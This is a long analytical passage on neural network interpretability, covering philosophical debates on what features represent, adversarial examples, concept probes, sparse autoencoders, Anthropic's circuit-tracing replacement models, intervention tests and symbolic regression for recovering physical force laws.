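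This would probably expose the sky unit, because its activity would be high around the aeroplane and low on it. Räz raises a harder case. Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had also learned the concept "airplane", but Räz replies that the network may have been responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The shiny tube and the aeroplane occupy the same pixels, so their overlap scores are the same.

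He traces the difficulty to two philosophical problems. Network dissection assigns labels only from a fixed list. If "shiny tube" is not on the list, a feature may be labeled "airplane" only because no better label was available. Philosophers call this the argument from a bad lot, after Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation we have may still be false. Letting people inspect the image regions and suggest their own names removes this limit but raises a version of W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, because several descriptions fit the same region.

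Both problems arise because a set of example images shows only some of the things a concept applies to (its extension), and many concepts with different meanings apply to the same examples. Räz concludes that methods which specify or recognise concepts through examples give unreliable results, because the examples do not fully determine what the concepts mean. This includes methods in which users supply their own images, although users can at least choose more varied ones.

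Researchers can test whether a feature stands for "aeroplane" or "shiny tube" by showing the network a matt black aeroplane and a polished pipe, since the two names predict different responses. Each such test eliminates a rival name but leaves others possible. This is usual in science and is no reason to reject every name, but a claim about what a feature stands for should come with a list of the alternatives that someone has tested.

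Räz makes two similar suggestions. One is to combine methods that work differently and trust a concept more when several of them find it. He thinks the methods are independent enough because, for example, some search existing pictures for concepts, while feature visualisation constructs a new picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. For the sky unit, a constructed picture might be blue all over, with no aeroplane, which would cast doubt on the name "aeroplane". Two methods that relied on ordinary photographs of aeroplanes could easily agree on the wrong name, because both sets of photographs would also show sky.

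He also suggests building artificial datasets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, along with the classes to be predicted. Researchers could then check whether a method recovers concepts they know are in the pictures. He acknowledges that it would be difficult to find a principled way to decide what to label. Some units may also have no single right name, since researchers have found units that respond to seemingly unrelated things such as cats and cars.

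### Functional concept proxies

Boge approaches this question by asking whether networks have concepts. He adopts a modest account on which even some animals have them. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even if he had never seen them before. On this account, concepts are fairly stable but revisable, and they connect meaningfully with other concepts. We have reason to attribute concepts when they explain what an animal or person can do.

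Boge is reluctant to say that networks have concepts even in this sense, and proposes that they have "functional concept proxies" instead. A functional concept proxy is something in a system that plays the same causal roles as a concept for a particular set of tasks, but fails to do so for some task outside that set. The tree units in the image generator are an example, because they do for the generator roughly what the concept of a tree does for someone drawing one. ("Proxy" has a different meaning here from the one it has for a laterality marker. Boge's proxies stand in for human concepts, whereas the marker is a proxy for a disease.)

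Boge's evidence that these are only proxies includes the same generator's mistakes. Some of its units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that a system which links beds with meaningless smudges has probably learned correlations between patterns of pixels, without any understanding of beds. This seems a little hasty. If the bedrooms looked better without those units, the smudges may have been a separate fault that tells us little about what the system learned about beds. Boge's more general point, that these networks lack many of the connections between concepts that people have, does not depend on the smudges.

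Whether a feature corresponds to something real may not depend on who is right about concepts. The height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature, though a thermometer has no concepts. A network's feature could likewise track failing lungs without the network understanding what a lung is.

Having a functional concept proxy also isn't enough for correspondence. Boge's definition is deliberately permissive. He says that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person because its designers built one in, and he finds deep networks special because they can develop such proxies themselves. By the same standard, the sky unit arguably counts as a proxy for the concept of an aeroplane if the only tasks are sorting pictures in which aeroplanes always appear against the sky and other things never do. The claim that a network has such a proxy is therefore informative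 only if we know which tasks it covers, just as a fidelity score is informative only if we know which inputs it was measured on.

### Do networks represent their targets?

Much of the philosophical debate concerns whether a whole network represents its target, the thing it makes predictions about. Duede thinks people get confused here because "representation" has two meanings. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often use it functionally, to mean a pattern of activity that affects what a system does. Philosophers of science usually use it relationally, to mean a model that resembles, corresponds to or denotes something else. Information and use are enough for representation in the functional sense, while tracking and reality concern the relation to the world.

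Duede grants that networks represent their targets to some extent, because people interpret the inputs and outputs as quantities in the world, such as height in centimetres. But he doubts that the hidden units and weights represent individual parts of the target. He says that interpretation often starts as an account of how the model reaches its outputs and then "slips quietly" towards claims about the world. He concludes that we should regard deep networks as highly idealised models, which leave out or distort most features of what they represent.

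One of Duede's arguments is that networks distribute what they have learned over many units. Retraining a network, or changing a single weight, can alter what every unit contributes, so he sees no reason to expect an individual unit to have a specific meaning. This is a good reason not to assume in advance that a unit means something, but it does not show that no unit does. Every training run could produce some unit, or combination of units, that tracks a given property, even if it is a different one each time. Words are contingent in a similar way and still have meanings. Duede's conclusion is about what we are generally justified in believing, so it leaves open that evidence about a particular feature could establish what that feature means.

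Sullivan's account of representation is less demanding. She compares networks to highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard, and argues that a model can represent its target without being similar to it, as long as people can interpret the model in a way that supports correct conclusions about the target. An underground railway map, for example, distorts most distances and directions, but passengers who know how to read it can work out where to change trains.

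This removes the objection that a network's vectors of numbers look nothing like moles or proteins, but interpreting a particular feature still takes just as much evidence. If we read the sky unit as "aeroplane", we draw false conclusions about the 50 aeroplanes without sky and the 50 skies without aeroplanes, where reading it as "sky" would give true ones. We still need the tests for tracking to find out which reading is correct.

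Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies to Sullivan that scientists usually read off an ordinary network's prediction and infer that the world will be as predicted, rather than dividing the network into parts and taking each part to stand for something, as they do with a toy model. Kieval argues that such networks therefore fall short of representing their targets, according to theories that explain representation by a relation such as similarity, because nobody has connected the parts of the model to the features of the target.

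They also do poorly on "deflationary" theories, which say only that a model represents something if scientists can justifiably use it to answer questions about that thing. One such theory lists five requirements, and Kieval finds that the use of generic networks fails to meet one of them, characterisation, which is interpreting the model's elements in light of background knowledge about the target. A still more relaxed theory could count any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation, but he worries that this would leave almost nothing of the idea.

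Kieval says that methods for looking inside a network aim to show that it uses information about some property and that this information helps cause accurate predictions. In his view, showing this explains the model but need not give people a representation they can use to reason about the world. He is right if the only evidence is that the network uses the information. His objection is weaker if researchers have also shown that a feature tracks the property under varied conditions, because they have then begun to supply the interpretation he finds missing.

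Kieval proposes a partial remedy: building theoretical knowledge into the network's architecture. For example, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, constrains its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Kieval argues that well-chosen constraints give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that a network has learned real structure in its target. He accepts that what the network has learned would remain largely inaccessible. The constraint may therefore support trust in the network as a whole, but it does not tell us what any particular feature stands for, because the triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, not just those in a protein.

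Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that remarkable predictive success supports the view that some AI systems accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. But these aspects could include sky in one dataset and aeroplanes in another, so we would need separate evidence that a specific feature corresponds to something real.

### Real features that nobody can name

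A feature may be real even if people have no name for it. The clearest illustrations are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In 2014, researchers added faint, carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but a network that had correctly classified the original photograph classified the altered one as a gibbon, with greater confidence.

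In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered an alternative to the obvious interpretation that the network had never learned anything real about pandas. As Boge summarises, they argued that the failures came from the networks' "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". These features help to predict the right answer on new pictures, but tiny changes to a picture can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues called them useful non-robust features and noted that they may be fragile only by a human standard of which pictures are similar.

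A simple calculation shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels and belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The brightness of each pixel, measured from some baseline, is

$$x_i = 0.05\,y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the average over all 10,000 pixels is centred on $0.05\,y$ with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign gives the wrong class only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million pictures.

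Subtracting $0.1\,y$ from every pixel changes each one by a tenth of the ordinary noise, so a person would hardly notice, but it moves the average to $-0.05\,y$ and makes the classification almost always wrong. The difference in average brightness was a real regularity in the original pictures, and people missed it because they cannot add up 10,000 faint signals by eye.

The calculation does not show where the regularity comes from. One class of animal might really have slightly paler fur, or someone might have photographed that class with a different camera. Cameron Buckner drew this distinction in a 2020 reply to the debate over adversarial examples. As Boge reports, he divided predictive features that people find inscrutable into artefacts and patterns that are inherent in the data but "detectable only by non-human processing". Of the four conditions, both kinds can meet those of information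 and use, but they differ on reality.

Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could often predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial image, so some of the features networks respond to may be less alien than they seem. Boge replies that they used only a selection of images. He points to 2019 work by Kang and colleagues, in which networks trained to resist one kind of adversarial image still tended to fail on others, including pictures with simulated snow. Heavier snow was not generally more likely to cause a mistake, although it hid more of the object. Boge takes such results as evidence that the networks rely on distributions of pixels that match no human concept. They may well do so, but such distributions can still have real causes.

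Duede is more dismissive and calls the statistical shortcuts that networks use on popular image collections "nonsense" because they involve regions that mean nothing to people. The description is fair if those regions merely reflect how people assembled the collections, but their lack of meaning to people does not establish that. To find out, someone has to compare pictures from different sources.

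Boge has since argued that this point raises a problem for science. Researchers often compare networks that learn shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse who appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge describes the reverse, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network may succeed because it has learned a real and widely useful feature of its subject for which scientists don't yet have a concept. Its predictions would be correct, but people would not understand why. Buckner saw such features mainly as an opportunity for science. Boge worries that prediction will advance faster than understanding, though he says deep networks don't make this inevitable.

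His example is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the position of a simulated pendulum. One unit in its narrow middle layer matched the pendulum's damping, and another matched the constant that governs its restoring force. The researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew which variables to plot against the units' activity. If the network had learned something as unfamiliar as quantum-mechanical spin once was, they might not have been able to make sense of the same plots.

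Boge had earlier distinguished opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Räz draws on this distinction when he notes that even with a correct theory of how training works, we might be unable to say which concepts a given network contains. The Actually Smart Hans problem arises when we have no terms for what the network has learned.

It is hard to test whether an unnamed feature tracks something real, because nobody knows which correlated factors to remove. Researchers can still gather evidence by collecting data under different conditions. If the feature stops being predictive when they switch to a different camera, it was probably an artefact of the camera. If it stays predictive across many instruments and places, a real cause is more likely, although the feature could still come from an unnoticed habit shared by everyone who collects such data.

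A surrogate can make such a feature look like a proxy because the analyst chooses the surrogate's terms. Suppose a network detects a disease partly from a texture in X-rays that no radiologist has described, and the texture is more common in older patients. A surrogate tree that includes age as a variable could reproduce many of the network's predictions by branching on age. A reader might conclude that the network relies on a crude proxy, when it has actually found a new sign of the disease.

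## Whether models fitted to a network's internal activity close the gap

Studying a network's hidden quantities instead of its outputs would immediately distinguish the two absolute-value networks. But a large network can have millions of unlabelled hidden numbers, so researchers often fit a second, simpler model to the internal activity to make sense of it. That model is also a kind of surrogate, and it too can match its target closely without working in the same way.

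### Concept probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's hidden activity. Suppose a doctor goes through the sepsis records and labels each hour according to whether the patient's breathing was failing. Researchers could then run the sepsis network on these records, save the 100 numbers $z_t$ for each hour, and fit

$$p_t = \sigma(v \cdot z_t + b)$$

to the doctor's labels. If $p_t$ predicts the labels well for new patients, the network's activity contains information about failing breathing. The surrogate tree could not have shown this, because it never used $z_t$. If the network had discarded the information, the probe would fail.

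The weights $v$ also define a direction in the space of the network's activity. In 2018, Kim and colleagues called such a direction a concept activation vector and proposed measuring how much the output changes when the activity moves a small step along it. The measurement is meant to show whether the network uses the information it carries about the concept.

The measurement can mislead when two things usually occur together. Suppose one hidden number, $z_1$, rises when a patient's breathing fails, and another, $z_2$, rises when staff increase the patient's oxygen. If the two almost always rise together, a probe for failing breathing that favours small weights will weight both about equally, so $v$ is roughly (0.71, 0.71). If the network's output depends only on $z_2$, with a weight of 1, a step of length 1 along $v$ still raises the weighted sum behind the output by 0.71. The network would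 then seem to use failing breathing, even though it uses only the staff's response.

Some concept-based explanations don't use the network's internal activity. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to extract concepts from the original data and small decision trees to predict a black box's outputs from those concepts. It requires the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the data. The method needs no concept labels, but it is still a surrogate for outputs. Its concepts describe the data in a way that helps to predict $h$, and $h$ may compute none of them.

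### Measuring the faithfulness of concept explanations

Other methods automatically search a network's activity for concept directions, for example by grouping similar patterns of activity, and give each direction an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) observe in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that researchers who propose such a method tend to evaluate it with their own new measure. Kumar and Ahuja tested two of these measures on explanations of known quality.

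One test started with a perfect explanation of an image classifier, built from the weights of the classifier's final layer. The explanation's importance scores were replaced with random numbers, and then its directions were randomized too. A sound measure should give a worse score after each change. One measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it ignores them. Under one version of another measure, agreement with the classifier's top choice was 9% for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one. That measure trains an extra network with about a million adjustable numbers, which can apparently compensate for meaningless concepts.

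Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its importance, adds up the results for each class and compares the totals with the network's outputs. SURF passed the test and also revealed a weakness in the agreement rate. When the directions were correct but the importances were random, the explanation still picked the classifier's top class for 97.5% of images, but its probabilities were off by 0.862 on a scale from 0 to 1.

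They then scored seven published methods, allowing each five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195 on the same scale. Another method, ICE, agreed with the classifier's top choice 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. When the task was estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and those of a method called CDISCO differed by 32.6 years.

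Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This may be harsh on the sparse autoencoder, because they set no threshold for an acceptable error. They also tested only the final layer. But they make a good case that researchers had overstated how faithful the other methods were.

A perfect SURF score would not identify the network's concepts either. Suppose an output is $3z_1 + 4z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are hidden numbers in the network. One explanation could use a single concept in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an importance of 5, and another could use two concepts, one for each hidden number, with importances of 3 and 4. Both reproduce the output exactly for every input, and SURF cannot distinguish them because it scores explanations by comparing outputs, even though it starts from internal activity.

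### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

A simplified version of a network's internals can also match the network on familiar data but diverge from it elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict which bracket should close next, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Transformers use earlier parts of a text through a mechanism called attention, which compares two sets of vectors called keys and queries.

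Researchers often simplify such vectors by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this, put the simplified vectors back into the network and checked whether its predictions changed. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

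The simplified vectors still showed coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but had lost finer distinctions that the network needed to process unfamiliar strings. A direction that accounts for little of the variation in a network's activity can still strongly affect its output.

Friedman and colleagues also simplified the network so that it attended to only one earlier bracket at a time. This version closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

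A similar gap appeared in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. One attention component seemed to copy words that had appeared earlier in the code. When researchers simplified it, the network made the same prediction as before for 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in programming languages it had not been trained on. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The results show that a close match on familiar data doesn't rule out a worse match on unfamiliar data, but how common the problem is in large models remains unclear, because the networks were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

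### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity. Only a few features are active at once, so they rarely interfere much with each other.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. Write $z$ for the network's activity at one point. An encoder turns $z$ into a much longer list of numbers $a$, called latents, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

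$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each latent $a_j$ has a direction $d_j$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. LIME's objective similarly has one term for disagreement and one for complexity. Neither term in the SAE's objective includes the network's output, so an SAE can reconstruct details of the activity that the network never uses.

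The latents that researchers often call "features" are features of the SAE, and they may not match the features the network uses. Suppose a network has one direction for fever and another for a fast pulse, and uses them separately. For a patient with both, the activity is (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this exactly from two latents with a value of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. It could also rebuild it exactly from a single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with a value of about 1.41, which gives a lower penalty. Training therefore favours the single latent if enough patients have both symptoms. The SAE would then contain a latent for "fever with fast pulse", although the network has no such feature.

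Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can recover known directions. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They made some directions much more common than others, as happens in real networks, and trained four types of SAE on this activity. All four reconstructed it with an explained variance (R squared) of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

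When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. Since TopK could recover the directions, the other types of SAE failed because of how they fit the data. On a real network, nobody has a list of the true directions, so nobody can check which SAE has recovered them.

### Interpretable features from random networks

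Researchers who lack such a list often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe what activates its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether an SAE can pass this test when the network has learned nothing.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made versions of each model with random weights, in some cases matching the average size and spread of the trained weights. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activity of the trained and random versions and picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A language model then wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and used the description to judge which words in other examples would activate the latent.

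In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. A network with random weights has no learned features, so an accurate description of a latent doesn't show that the network has learned what the description mentions.

Many latents of the random versions still had some meaning, however, because they responded to one particular word or a few. A random network processes a word in much the same way each time it appears, so its activity contains information about which word it received. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input for each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, the descriptions of the latents did little better than chance.

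A little algebra shows how structure in the input can survive random weights. If the activity $z$ is a sum of a few directions, $z = \sum_j a_j d_j$, and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix $R$, the result is

$$Rz = \sum_j a_j (R d_j).$$

The directions have changed, but the same few coefficients are active. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which of these effects explains their main result.

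Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed lower in random models. They also discuss an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, which found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. They therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score isn't enough to show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing learned in trained networks.

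### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but kept parts of the SAE random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points. A third used random encoder weights, so chance largely determined what activated each latent. If the usual tests detect real features, SAEs with random parts should do much worse than fully trained ones.

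In one test, researchers record the latents for "Paris", replace some with those for "Tokyo", and run the language model on the altered activity. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages these two kinds of success. The results below are for activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and the two columns are for different types of SAE.

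| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how close the second version comes to the fully trained one, but this version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that starts at random can therefore stay within the limit and still become strongly aligned with something the SAE has learned.

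The two versions with fully fixed parts are better controls, and they did clearly worse on both tests in the table. The tests are therefore somewhat sensitive to what an SAE has learned, but the fixed versions still scored well enough that a moderate score is not convincing evidence of such learning.

A third test, which looks for the single latent that best predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review, was less informative. At one setting, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. An SAE with more than 70,000 latents will probably have a few that match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

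### Anthropic's replacement model

An SAE describes a network's activity at one point but not how that activity produces the activity at the next point. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to describe this process in language models built by their company, Anthropic. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of units that process the information at each word. The researchers replaced these blocks with a simpler model called a cross-layer transcoder.

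Write $z^\ell$ for the activity that reaches layer $\ell$ and $m^\ell$ for the output of the block there. The transcoder computes

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,z^\ell), \qquad \hat{m}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers in $a^\ell$ are the transcoder's features, and each can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{m}^\ell$ and $m^\ell$, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

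The transcoder is a surrogate in almost the original sense, because researchers fit it to the inputs and outputs of blocks inside the network. The problem with the two absolute-value networks can recur here, because two blocks that compute $|x|$ in different ways produce the same training data for a transcoder.

An 18-layer test model matched its original prediction of the most likely next word or word fragment for 50% of prompts when the transcoder replaced its blocks. The test was hard because the researchers used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% even with 10 million features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features.

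To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". They keep the attention patterns as they were in the original model and add an error term at each block to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the block's. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed. If $g$ is any substitute for $h$ and $p$ is the prompt, then

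$$g_p(x) = g(x) + \bigl(h(p) - g(p)\bigr)$$

equals $h(p)$ at $x = p$, even if $g$ is useless. SHAP's match with the prediction it explains is also guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues say plainly that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism.

The size of the error terms is more informative. The researchers draw a graph of how the prompt's words and the active features influence the output, and include the errors as separate, unexplained points. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's words by way of the features, and the rest came from error terms.

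Ameisen and colleagues also report that their graphs show what information attention moved between words but not why attention moved it. Their transcoder can also merge steps that the original model takes separately. In an example about capital cities and their countries, transcoders fitted to each layer separately showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but wrong about how the original model works if that model contains the chain.

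According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended this work.

### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can test an internal explanation by changing the network's activity, which is the best reply to all these doubts. To test a claim that a feature causes a certain output, they can suppress the feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Switching off a unit was enough to tell the two absolute-value networks apart, but an output surrogate does not predict the effect of such a change.

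In one of many such tests, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. The graph suggested that one set of features computed the last digit of the sum while another estimated its size. The researchers then set each feature for a number ending in 6 to the negative of its original value. Activity fell in the downstream last-digit features but hardly changed in the size features, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, which is good evidence that the two processes are partly separate.

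The new last digit is harder to interpret. It is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. But when the researchers suppressed the features for 9 instead, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. They warn against reading much into these digits.

Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. This is much better evidence about mechanism than a match between outputs, because switching off features in the original model could have had quite different effects from those the graphs implied.

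The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the original model's outputs more often but did not match its mechanism more closely. Their responses to these changes were no more faithful, and the size of the effects was further off.

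An intervention can also succeed when the network does not use the feature. Suppose an output depends only on $z_1$, and someone pushes the activity one unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The output rises by 0.6 because part of the push was along $z_1$. A push in any other direction not perpendicular to $z_1$ would also change the output. This may partly explain why Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts fairly well with random directions, since their procedure learned which latents to replace.

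For a test to be convincing, researchers should therefore not only change the output but also predict the effect in advance, including what will stay the same, and compare it with the effects of equally large changes in random directions. The choice of settings also affects the result. In a test on acronyms, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers in which each intervention reduced the output most. This is reasonable for showing that an effect exists, but it probably exaggerates the effect's usual size. Given the results of Friedman and colleagues, it would also make sense to repeat such tests on unfamiliar data.

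Even a successful test checks only part of the mechanism. To suppress a transcoder feature, the researchers alter what the blocks pass to the rest of the model. This shows how later parts respond, but not whether the units inside the blocks computed the feature the way the transcoder does. The two blocks that compute $|x|$ differently would pass the same test.

Interventions therefore strengthen the evidence linking a network's outputs to its internal features. They can show that a network uses certain information and roughly how that information leads to the output, at least on the prompts tested. They do not establish that a feature corresponds to anything in the world because, as Oh and Jin argue, even a detailed account of a network's circuits describes only the network.

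In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "basketball". Their graph shows that features for Jordan promote basketball, and suppressing those features strongly affects the answer. If all the training text had said that Jordan played tennis, the model would probably have features for Jordan that promote tennis, and suppressing them could change the answer just as reliably. We know that the actual features reflect a fact about Jordan because we already know which sport he played.

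## Tests in physics, where the true law is known

We can check a network's features for Michael Jordan because we already know which sport he played. In physics, we can do the same kind of check on a whole law. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. Researchers can train a network $h$ on orbits, fit a formula $g$ to the network, and compare $g$ with the true law $f$. If the orbits are simulated, the researchers know $f$ for certain because they wrote it into the program.

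### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The user chooses the variables and the permitted operations, such as addition and division. The program then tries combinations, usually by keeping the formulas that best combine accuracy and simplicity, altering them at random and repeating. If the numbers are the outputs of a network, or of one part of it, the formula is a surrogate for it.

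The search returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, and someone has to choose among them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, count the variables, constants and operations in a formula to get its complexity $c$. They then choose the formula with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta c}.$$

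This rewards a large drop in error for a small increase in complexity. The table shows part of one search, for simulated bodies that attract each other with a force proportional to $1/r$. Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between two bodies.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\Delta y - 15.6\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
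| $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| $(4.55\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2 - 0.238$ | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The third formula ranks first, and it has the right form. A force of size $1/r$ has a horizontal part proportional to $\Delta x/r^2$ and a vertical part proportional to $\Delta y/r^2$, and the formula is a weighted sum of the two. It omits the mass of the body being pulled, which cancels when we convert the force into an acceleration.

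### Force laws from graph networks

Cranmer and colleagues fitted these formulas to one part of a graph network, a type of neural network that treats each body as a point connected to every other body. For each pair of bodies, a small network called the message function computes a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages for each body, and a second small network, the node function, turns the sum into a prediction. Write $v_i$ for the known properties of body $i$, such as its mass and position. The predicted acceleration is

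$$\hat{a}_i = \phi_v\Bigl(v_i,\ \sum_{j \ne i} \phi_e(v_i, v_j)\Bigr),$$

where $\phi_e$ is the message function and $\phi_v$ the node function.

The researchers trained such networks on simulations of four or eight particles and tried to recover four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The standard network, which used 100 numbers per message, yielded the correct law in none of the eight cases. A "bottleneck" version, which used two numbers per message in two dimensions and three in three dimensions, yielded it in all eight. A version that kept the 100 numbers but penalised large ones during training yielded it in six. A version that added random noise to the messages yielded it in four and predicted much less accurately.

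The standard and bottleneck networks predicted about equally well, so nobody could have told from the predictions which one would yield the correct law. In two dimensions, both had an error of 1.6 for gravity, and their errors for springs were 0.047 and 0.046.

The failures also do not show that the standard network lacked a representation of force. If a network predicts correctly for any number of bodies, it must do so for a body with a single neighbour. In that case the node function receives one message and outputs the acceleration caused by that neighbour, which is the force divided by the mass. The pairwise force is therefore available one step after the message, even if the message itself looks nothing like a force. Cranmer and colleagues looked for it in the message numbers that varied the most. (The argument is only approximate for their networks, which never saw a body with a single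 neighbour.)

They use similar reasoning to explain why the bottleneck works. When a message has no more numbers than a force has components, an accurate network can hardly avoid making it a force, or a fixed mixture of the force's components like the one in the table. The architecture therefore supplied much of the answer. The researchers assumed that bodies interact in pairs and that the effects add up, and they gave the network the masses and charges. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of this work, points out that the message function has the form of a force and the summing step that of the rule for combining forces.

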